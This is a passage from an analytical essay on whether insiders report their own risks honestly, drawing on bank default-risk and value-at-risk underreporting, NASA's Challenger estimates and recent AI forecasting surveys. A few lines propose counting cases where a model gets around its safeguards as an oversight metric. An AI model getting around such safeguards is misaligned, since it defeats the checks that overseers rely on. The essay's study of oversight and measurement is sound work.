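Long waits also weaken the incentive to correct a price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within ten years trades at 2 cents, and a well-informed employee thinks the true chance is 1%. She can bet against the catastrophe by paying 98 cents for a contract she expects to be worth 99 cents. Her expected return is about 0.1% a year, so she would do better with a savings account, and the price stays too high.

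Correcting a price that is too low looks more profitable. If the price is 1 cent and a trader thinks the true chance is 2%, she expects to double her money, a return of about 7% a year. But she collects only after a catastrophe, when the company may no longer exist and money may be of little use to her. The price could therefore be too high or too low without anyone having a good reason to trade.

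Some companies have settled questions about distant events early by using the market's own price on a set date before the outcome is known. For example, a contract on the price of oil in 2020 might pay according to the market's price in July 2012. Economists call this a beauty contest, because traders profit by guessing what other traders will think. If everyone at an AI company expects colleagues to stay calm about a risk, an employee who is privately worried can lose money by betting on her own opinion. Ford switched its feature markets to a similar format after about two weeks.

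Markets are better suited to narrower questions that settle quickly. A company could ask whether its next model will pass a particular test by June, or whether outside testers will get around its safeguards within 30 days. The company could estimate its employees' bias from the results of a few dozen such questions a year, although employees who can influence a test result might also bet on it.

The company still couldn't assume that the same bias applied to catastrophes. Google's employees were 24 points too optimistic about finishing projects but 11 points too pessimistic about outside news.

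A market on whether a model can replace a junior researcher within three months would fit Google's quarterly schedule well. But Google's record doesn't show which way an AI company's employees would be biased on that question, because they can have reasons to overrate or underrate a model.

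## Organizations that estimate their own results and risks

Little depended on most of the prices in Google's employee markets, but investors and regulators act on a company's forecast of its own earnings, a bank's estimate of its own losses or a space agency's estimate of the chance of a crash. The records of such estimates are evidence on two separate questions: whether insiders know more than outsiders, and whether they report what they know when doing so could hurt them.

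### Managers and outside analysts

Many companies forecast their own annual earnings per share. Outside analysts forecast the same figure, and the company later publishes the result, so researchers can check who was closer. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that managers have the advantage on matters specific to the company, where their own actions affect the result, while analysts are more accurate when a company's fortunes follow broad economic factors such as growth and energy costs.

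An airline's managers know before anyone else that they plan to retire some old planes, and roughly what that will cost. They have no such advantage in predicting the price of oil, which an analyst may follow for a living. Part of the managers' advantage may also come from control over the results rather than knowledge, since a manager who has promised a figure can cut spending to reach it.

Managers' forecasts become more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns, according to research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021). The proposed explanation is that managers can better infer how a downturn will affect their own company's earnings. A manager may be better at predicting which customers will cancel their orders, even if an analyst is better at predicting how deep the recession will be.

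By the same reasoning, an AI company's staff should have their clearest advantage in predicting things like how much new scaffolding will improve their model, and a much smaller advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt the model.

### Finance chiefs' 80% ranges

People who know a lot about a company can still misjudge how much they don't know. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the stock market's return that executives made over ten years. Each forecast included a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. If returns follow a normal distribution and the ranges were centred correctly, they should have been about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

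The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but they were still worst calibrated then. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The finance chiefs' central forecasts were unbiased. They widened their ranges after a return fell outside them, but the ranges remained far too narrow.

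A chief financial officer has no inside information about the whole stock market and gains nothing from giving a narrow forecast range, so a conflict of interest can't easily explain why the ranges are too narrow. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms, so inside knowledge doesn't seem to correct the error.

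Overconfidence of this kind can hide a threshold crossing even if the central estimate is unbiased. Suppose new safeguards start when AI multiplies a team's output by 2, and an employee estimates that it multiplies her team's output by 1.5, with an 80% range from 1.2 to 1.8. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution, her range implies a chance of less than 2% that the true figure is above 2. If she is as overconfident as the executives were, the chance is about 22%.

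### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a large bank use its own risk models to calculate its required capital, once its supervisor had approved the models. These banks produced the estimates themselves, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which had to hire an auditor.

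The most important estimate is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) shows how much capital a bank can save by lowering this estimate. For an unsecured company loan of €100, the standard rules required €8 of capital whatever the bank's estimate. Under an approved model, a default risk of 0.38%, the median in the paper's data, required about €5.19, while a risk of 0.54% required €6.09. A bank that reported 0.38% when the truth was 0.54% would hold 90 cents less capital for every €100 it lent.

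A bank's capital requirement rises fastest with estimated risk when that risk is low, so the bank saves the most capital by lowering its risk estimates for borrowers that already look safe. If too many of them default, the supervisor may demand a new model, but the supervisor needs several years of data to be confident that the old one was wrong.

### Two banks' estimates for the same borrower

Behn and colleagues studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012, concentrating on the 45 banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank reported default risks both for loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and for loans whose capital did not.

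| | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Capital did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported default risk | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks slightly overestimated the risk when the estimate had no effect on their capital, but underestimated it by about a third when a lower estimate saved them capital.

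The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's capital depended on its estimate and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the same event, because under most loan contracts a firm that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower.

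The loans with lower estimates of risk defaulted more often overall, which is evidence against the explanation that the banks knew something reassuring about the firms. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, even when lending to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that they recognized the risk when they set the price.

The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing firms that would default from those that would not. The banks' models could therefore rank borrowers well while understating how risky they all were. Similarly, buyers could believe Wolitzky's seller about which of two goods was better, but not about how good either one was.

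The bias was larger where banks had more to gain. Banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same firm than banks with more capital did. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the default rate was only 1.2 times the reported risk. Honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk banks underestimated by chance. If banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans would have risen by about €34.7 billion, or 76%.

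When an existing loan moved to an approved model, its estimated risk didn't change significantly, which suggests that nobody simply lowered the numbers. But estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than estimates for loans issued in the year before it, and by about one point more in 2010. Loans outside the approved models showed no such change. Bank staff may have left out unfavourable impressions that are hard for a supervisor to check, such as doubts about a firm's management.

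A less deliberate process could also have contributed. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the bank with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so its new loans will tend to be ones whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, although they think the interest rates show that banks knew the risks. They also stress that they are not alleging fraud. Their evidence that estimates were lower when banks gained from lowering them is much stronger than their evidence that anyone lowered them knowingly.

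### Trading losses that exceeded the banks' own estimates

Banks also use their own models to decide how much capital they need for trading. The usual measure is value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators call such a day an exception. A bank that reports a lower figure needs less capital now but can expect more exceptions later.

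Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their 497 observations each covered one bank for one quarter. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. This average should not depend on how risky the bank's trading is, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher risk estimate.

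| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate estimates | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The banks overestimated their risk in calm years and greatly underestimated it during the financial crisis. These errors nearly cancel out, so the banks look almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period.

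Many banks could have failed to foresee the crisis even if they had no wish to save capital, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. This removed the effects of lasting differences in modelling skill and of shocks common to all banks. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They roughly calculated that such a bank was reporting a value at risk about 20% too low.

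Another innocent explanation for this comparison is that a bank unusually badly prepared for the crisis might have both lost equity and had a poor model. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Banks with up to four exceptions in a year face no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank that expects to stay under the threshold therefore has a stronger reason to report cautiously than one that expects to exceed it anyway, which has less to lose from another exception.

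Banks likely to finish the year just over the threshold averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks likely to stay under it. When Begley and colleagues included only banks closer to the threshold, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. But the group over the threshold had only 24 observations, and a bank with several recent exceptions probably has a worse model than a bank with few. The test supports the idea that banks bias their estimates, but it separates bias from poor modelling less clearly than comparing two banks' estimates for the same German firm does.

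The relationship between low equity and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was in trouble. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one standard deviation fall in the equity ratio was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks therefore had the most reason to lower their figures when regulators most needed accurate ones.

### A later reversal in the average bias

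*Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in more recent figures. For loans to small and medium-sized companies by 45 banks across the European Union from 2017 to 2024, the reported default risk was on average 1.5 times the actual default rate.

Regulators had become stricter in the meantime. Behn and colleagues report that in 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models, with more than 200 on-site examinations. Casellina and colleagues suggest that banks have built larger safety margins into their estimates and that the data have improved. They can't show that supervision caused the whole change since the German study, because that study covered larger loans in one country. Banks are also supposed to estimate average defaults over many years, so their estimates will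 look too high in good years, and governments helped many companies through the pandemic.

The average also hides banks that still report too little risk. At the tenth percentile, a bank's estimate was only about half its actual default rate, and its creditors aren't protected by other banks' caution. A standard statistical test flagged risk as underestimated on 16.7% of the lending by value. The test assumes companies default independently, but many tend to default in the same bad years. After Casellina and colleagues allowed for this, the share fell to about 3%.

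A supervisor who learned from the German data that banks underestimate risk, and so raised every estimate by a fixed percentage, would have increased the average error in the later data. An AI company that measures its employees' bias once would face the same problem if it later changed the penalties for crossing a threshold.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle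 every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

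The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, but their estimate was more than 300 times higher than the managers' and much closer to the independent consultant's. Rocketdyne's engineers were outside NASA, but they were judging a product that their company had built. Anyone who compared "NASA's estimate" with "the outside estimate" would have missed both the disagreement within NASA and Rocketdyne's connection to the product.

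Feynman calculated the risk himself from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so by this estimate the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved.

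The shuttle's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, took an outside view of the solid rocket boosters, one of which destroyed Challenger, by looking at the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. For mature designs, 1 in 50 seemed more reasonable, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. A few weeks before the accident, a federal safety panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. The panel's leaders testified that they had raised the difference with NASA but could not stretch their analysis to match NASA's figure.

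NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They wrote in 1985 that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it did carry one. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The Los Angeles Times described 1 in 100,000 as the minimum level NASA officials used for safe spaceflight, so the managers may have treated a requirement as an estimate. Some of Google's new employees may have made a similar mistake when they bet that teams would meet their goals.

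NASA also became less strict about what counted as a problem. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters' joints by up to a third of their radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

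The engines' turbine blades had a similar history. NASA seems at first to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified. It later let some blades run for as long as 1,375 seconds, although inspectors had already found cracks at that point in tests. Officials then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

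NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The table shows how likely such losses would have been if the risk had been the same on every flight.

| Assumed risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 10% |
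| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a million | 0.1% |

The last column is the fairer test, because Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, when everyone knew that a shuttle could explode. Even so, a risk of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to reconcile with the record. The engineers' figure fits the record well, though a risk of 1 in 50 would fit about as well. The federal panel's figure covered only the boosters, which caused one of the two losses.

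People inside NASA therefore had a realistic idea of the danger, but the agency's official estimate did not reflect it. Feynman could not tell whether managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for the public or for themselves. An outside reviewer who asked only for the official estimate would not have learned of the disagreement.

### Famous failures and rare events

The shuttle estimates are well known because Challenger exploded. Commissions don't investigate organizations whose managers estimated a low risk and turned out to be right, and few people hear about staff who warned of a disaster that never came. So famous accidents can't show how often managers underestimate risk or how often engineers overestimate it.

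The bank studies are less selective, since they include banks that came through the crisis safely. But the German data begin in 2008, and almost all of the excess trading exceptions occurred from 2007 to 2009. Economists also had more reason to look for flattering estimates after a crisis than they would have in a quiet decade.

Bank losses are also much more common than catastrophes, which makes estimates of them easier to check. Behn and colleagues had several thousand defaults to compare with the banks' estimates, while the shuttle record contains only two losses. An AI company might have no catastrophes to count. Even if each of its models had a 1% chance of causing one, the company would have an 82% chance of releasing 20 models without a catastrophe.

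Smaller failures can provide some of the missing evidence. Feynman argued that if the shuttle's real risk was not tiny, troubles and near failures would appear first, within a reasonable number of flights. An AI company could count the times a model got around its safeguards, much as regulators count a bank's exceptions. The company would have to define those incidents in advance, or its staff could reclassify them, as NASA did with the cracked blades.

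## Surveys of AI insiders and outsiders, and how their forecasts turned out

Economists could check German banks' estimates against thousands of defaults. Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record, but since 2025 several surveys have included precise questions with specific dates, and some of those dates have passed. Researchers can also use a survey to ask people inside and outside AI companies the same question.

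### When the groups expect advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

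In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast AI's "time horizon" on METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed at about 80% of the software tasks that take a human expert three hours.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
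|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost every kind of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

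These dates are easy to misread, because panelists gave them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert thought there was only an 80% chance of that. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They imply an even chance only some time between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

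Superforecasters initially expected slightly less progress than experts did, but the gap has since narrowed. Both groups rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed.

The leaders of the top AI companies expected much faster progress than either group did. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected.

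It is harder to tell whether ordinary employees agree with their leaders. In LEAP's 2025 results, computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. But "industry" covers more than the leading AI companies. Of the 277 experts who answered a LEAP (2025) survey about AI and science, 57 were industry professionals. Even if a quarter of those 57 worked at leading AI companies, the group's median would mostly reflect the other members' answers.

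### Interviews with lab and academic researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared the views of researchers with different employers more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI would automate AI research and whether this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

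Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even human experts struggle to recognize such ideas in advance. Both groups had exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

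The researchers also worked in very different environments. All those at frontier companies said they regularly talked with colleagues about AI improving itself, and some said management encouraged this. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted the transcripts for the charts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how each group reasons than of how common each opinion is.

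An older analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, found a similar pattern in a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. People working specifically on general AI typically gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers.

### Selection, incentives or information?

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested three explanations for the divide:

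- **Selection:** "deep believers" leave universities to join AI companies.
- **Incentives:** companies have investors to impress, so they may exaggerate what AI can do.
- **Information:** people inside the companies have watched AI improve and have seen earlier objections fail.

Incentives affect academics too. One interviewee said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and another said they might lose funding. A gap between company researchers' forecasts and academics' forecasts therefore doesn't measure the company researchers' bias, because the academics may be biased in the other direction.

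AI Impacts argued that selection effects account for at most the whole gap of about two decades, because wishful thinking would probably also make forecasts by people working on general AI earlier. But this limit could be too low if working on general AI also teaches people how hard it is, which would push their forecasts later and hide some of the selection bias. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could push forecasts in either direction.

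Selection matters more when the selected group also makes more public predictions. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in AI Impacts' data, 13 came from researchers on general AI and 16 from other AI researchers. An average of public predictions would therefore mostly have reflected the opinions of people who had chosen to work on AI.

A single survey of current employees and outsiders can't separate the three explanations, because all of them can predict that employees will give earlier dates. Other comparisons could help:

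| Comparison | If selection explains the gap | If incentives explain it | If information explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person before and after joining a company | Little change | Forecast becomes earlier | Forecast becomes earlier |
| Outsiders before and after seeing internal evidence | Little change | Little change | Forecast becomes earlier |
| Employees before and after giving up their shares and jobs | Little change | Forecast becomes later | Little change at first |

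Field and colleagues came closest to the last comparison by interviewing four former employees, whose views were mixed. Four people are too few to draw conclusions from, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues. LEAP follows the same people for three years, so its data could allow the first comparison if enough panelists changed jobs.

Some evidence suggests that access to internal information affects forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated a factor of about 2 after seeing Anthropic's internal data.

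### What the groups say about catastrophe

People who expect faster AI progress aren't necessarily more worried about it. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the public expected the slowest progress, but only 42% thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good overall, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected the eight-hour time horizon soonest.

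That question was about AI's overall effect, so a person could expect a good outcome while still fearing a small chance of disaster. Field and colleagues asked about danger more directly. Twenty of their 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees who weren't very concerned were mostly academics.

The company researchers therefore tended to expect faster progress and to take its dangers seriously, which doesn't fit the idea that commercial incentives simply make employees play down risk. But an employee can believe that AI in general is dangerous and still underestimate the danger of the model her company wants to release next month.

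In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts had chosen to study AI, so selection could explain some of the difference.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast far more than who answers it. The experts' figure in the XPT was about eight times the superforecasters'. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a much larger difference between two versions of a question in another of the institute's surveys. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When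 they gave it as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

A company that compares its employees' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe with outsiders' needs to use the same question wording and answer format for both groups. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of the questionnaire for the effect of working at the company.

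### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The same post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), led the institute to correct how it reported one of LEAP's main results. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

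An expert's forecast of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" doesn't show how likely she thinks it is that most of the panel will choose it. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 25% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 75% chance that only 5% will, so she expects about 24% on average. Another expert is certain that exactly 24% will choose it, because panelists always disagree. Both answer 24%, but the first sees a 25% chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees none.

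A LEAP report author replied that the institute had deliberately asked people to predict the panel's later judgement so that it could reward accurate answers. The author defended presenting the results as probabilities but agreed that the report should explain them better. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement, which the post's author confirmed in a comment there.

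The post also argued that the slow scenario was too advanced. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for less progress, which might have made them expect more progress. The report's author answered that "slow" was meant to include anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

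Progress has since overtaken part of the slow scenario, in which AI rarely found new solutions to difficult problems and humans made nearly all scientific breakthroughs. The household robots need to be judged separately, and the dispute shows how hard it is to describe AI progress on a single scale.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

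Their median forecasts for five AI benchmarks were fairly accurate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

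The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on Cybench and OSWorld. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected them by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. Forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and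 the result was about 0.6%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating? | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

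The three median forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove that people forecast risk ratings badly, but the same people were much better at forecasting benchmarks.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen forecasters gave and concluded that some had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report dangerous capabilities. OpenAI raised its rating for weapons even though a higher rating was bad news. The rating could still have been biased, since an impartial assessor might have raised it sooner.

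Forecasts of a company's own risk ratings can also become impossible to check if the company stops rating that risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the forecast for the fourth question can't be scored.

### Forecasts of the time horizon in 2026

When LEAP's spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied that it would double about every 216 days. That was close to the long-run pace of about 210 days. But the pace had already sped up to about 135 days in 2025, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. If the experts had extrapolated from that year alone, they would have forecast about 5.6 hours. (Greenblatt's figures are for the 50% time horizon, but METR says that the two trends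 are very similar.)

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was only 18 minutes higher, with more than seven months to go. It was almost certainly too low as well, since even at the slower long-run pace the time horizon would have passed it within about a month.

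Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a similar mistake. In January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had since joined METR, concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

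A year earlier, Greenblatt had erred in the other direction, expecting too much progress. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably convincing, and thought it might mean a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He made his estimate of the 2026 research speedup, which was too low, after that.

Scoring these forecasts is getting harder because the tests can't reliably measure the most capable models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its tests couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. A forecast made for the old tests may score differently against the new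 ones.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two forecasts wrong by the same factor can therefore misjudge AI's ability by very different amounts.

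METR's tests are also a poor guide to how long a task AI can handle in an ordinary job, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. At 80% success, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Figures from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, were more than 110 times as long as either. Applied to real research tasks, benchmark forecasts would have greatly overestimated the length of task AI could handle, even though many of them were too low for the benchmarks themselves.

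### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which humans had solved one. In 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to Victoria Bazir's summary of the results, a 20% chance by 2030.

In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

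The forecast's accuracy depends on which date is scored. The 60% forecast for 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than guessing, but the 20% forecast for 2030 has a much worse score of 0.64. The median expert correctly thought that AI would probably do it, but expected it to take far longer than it did.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't reflect. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A single result can't show that either group was badly calibrated.

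Seventeen forecasters on the website Metaculus answered a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The AI had to settle one of the seven problems without human help, and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. The forecasters' median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. They were also too cautious about the mathematics, though the publication requirement gave them a reason to choose a later date.

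### Company leaders' own deadlines

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

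OpenAI's evidence shows that its researchers relied heavily on AI. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Across the research organization, AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

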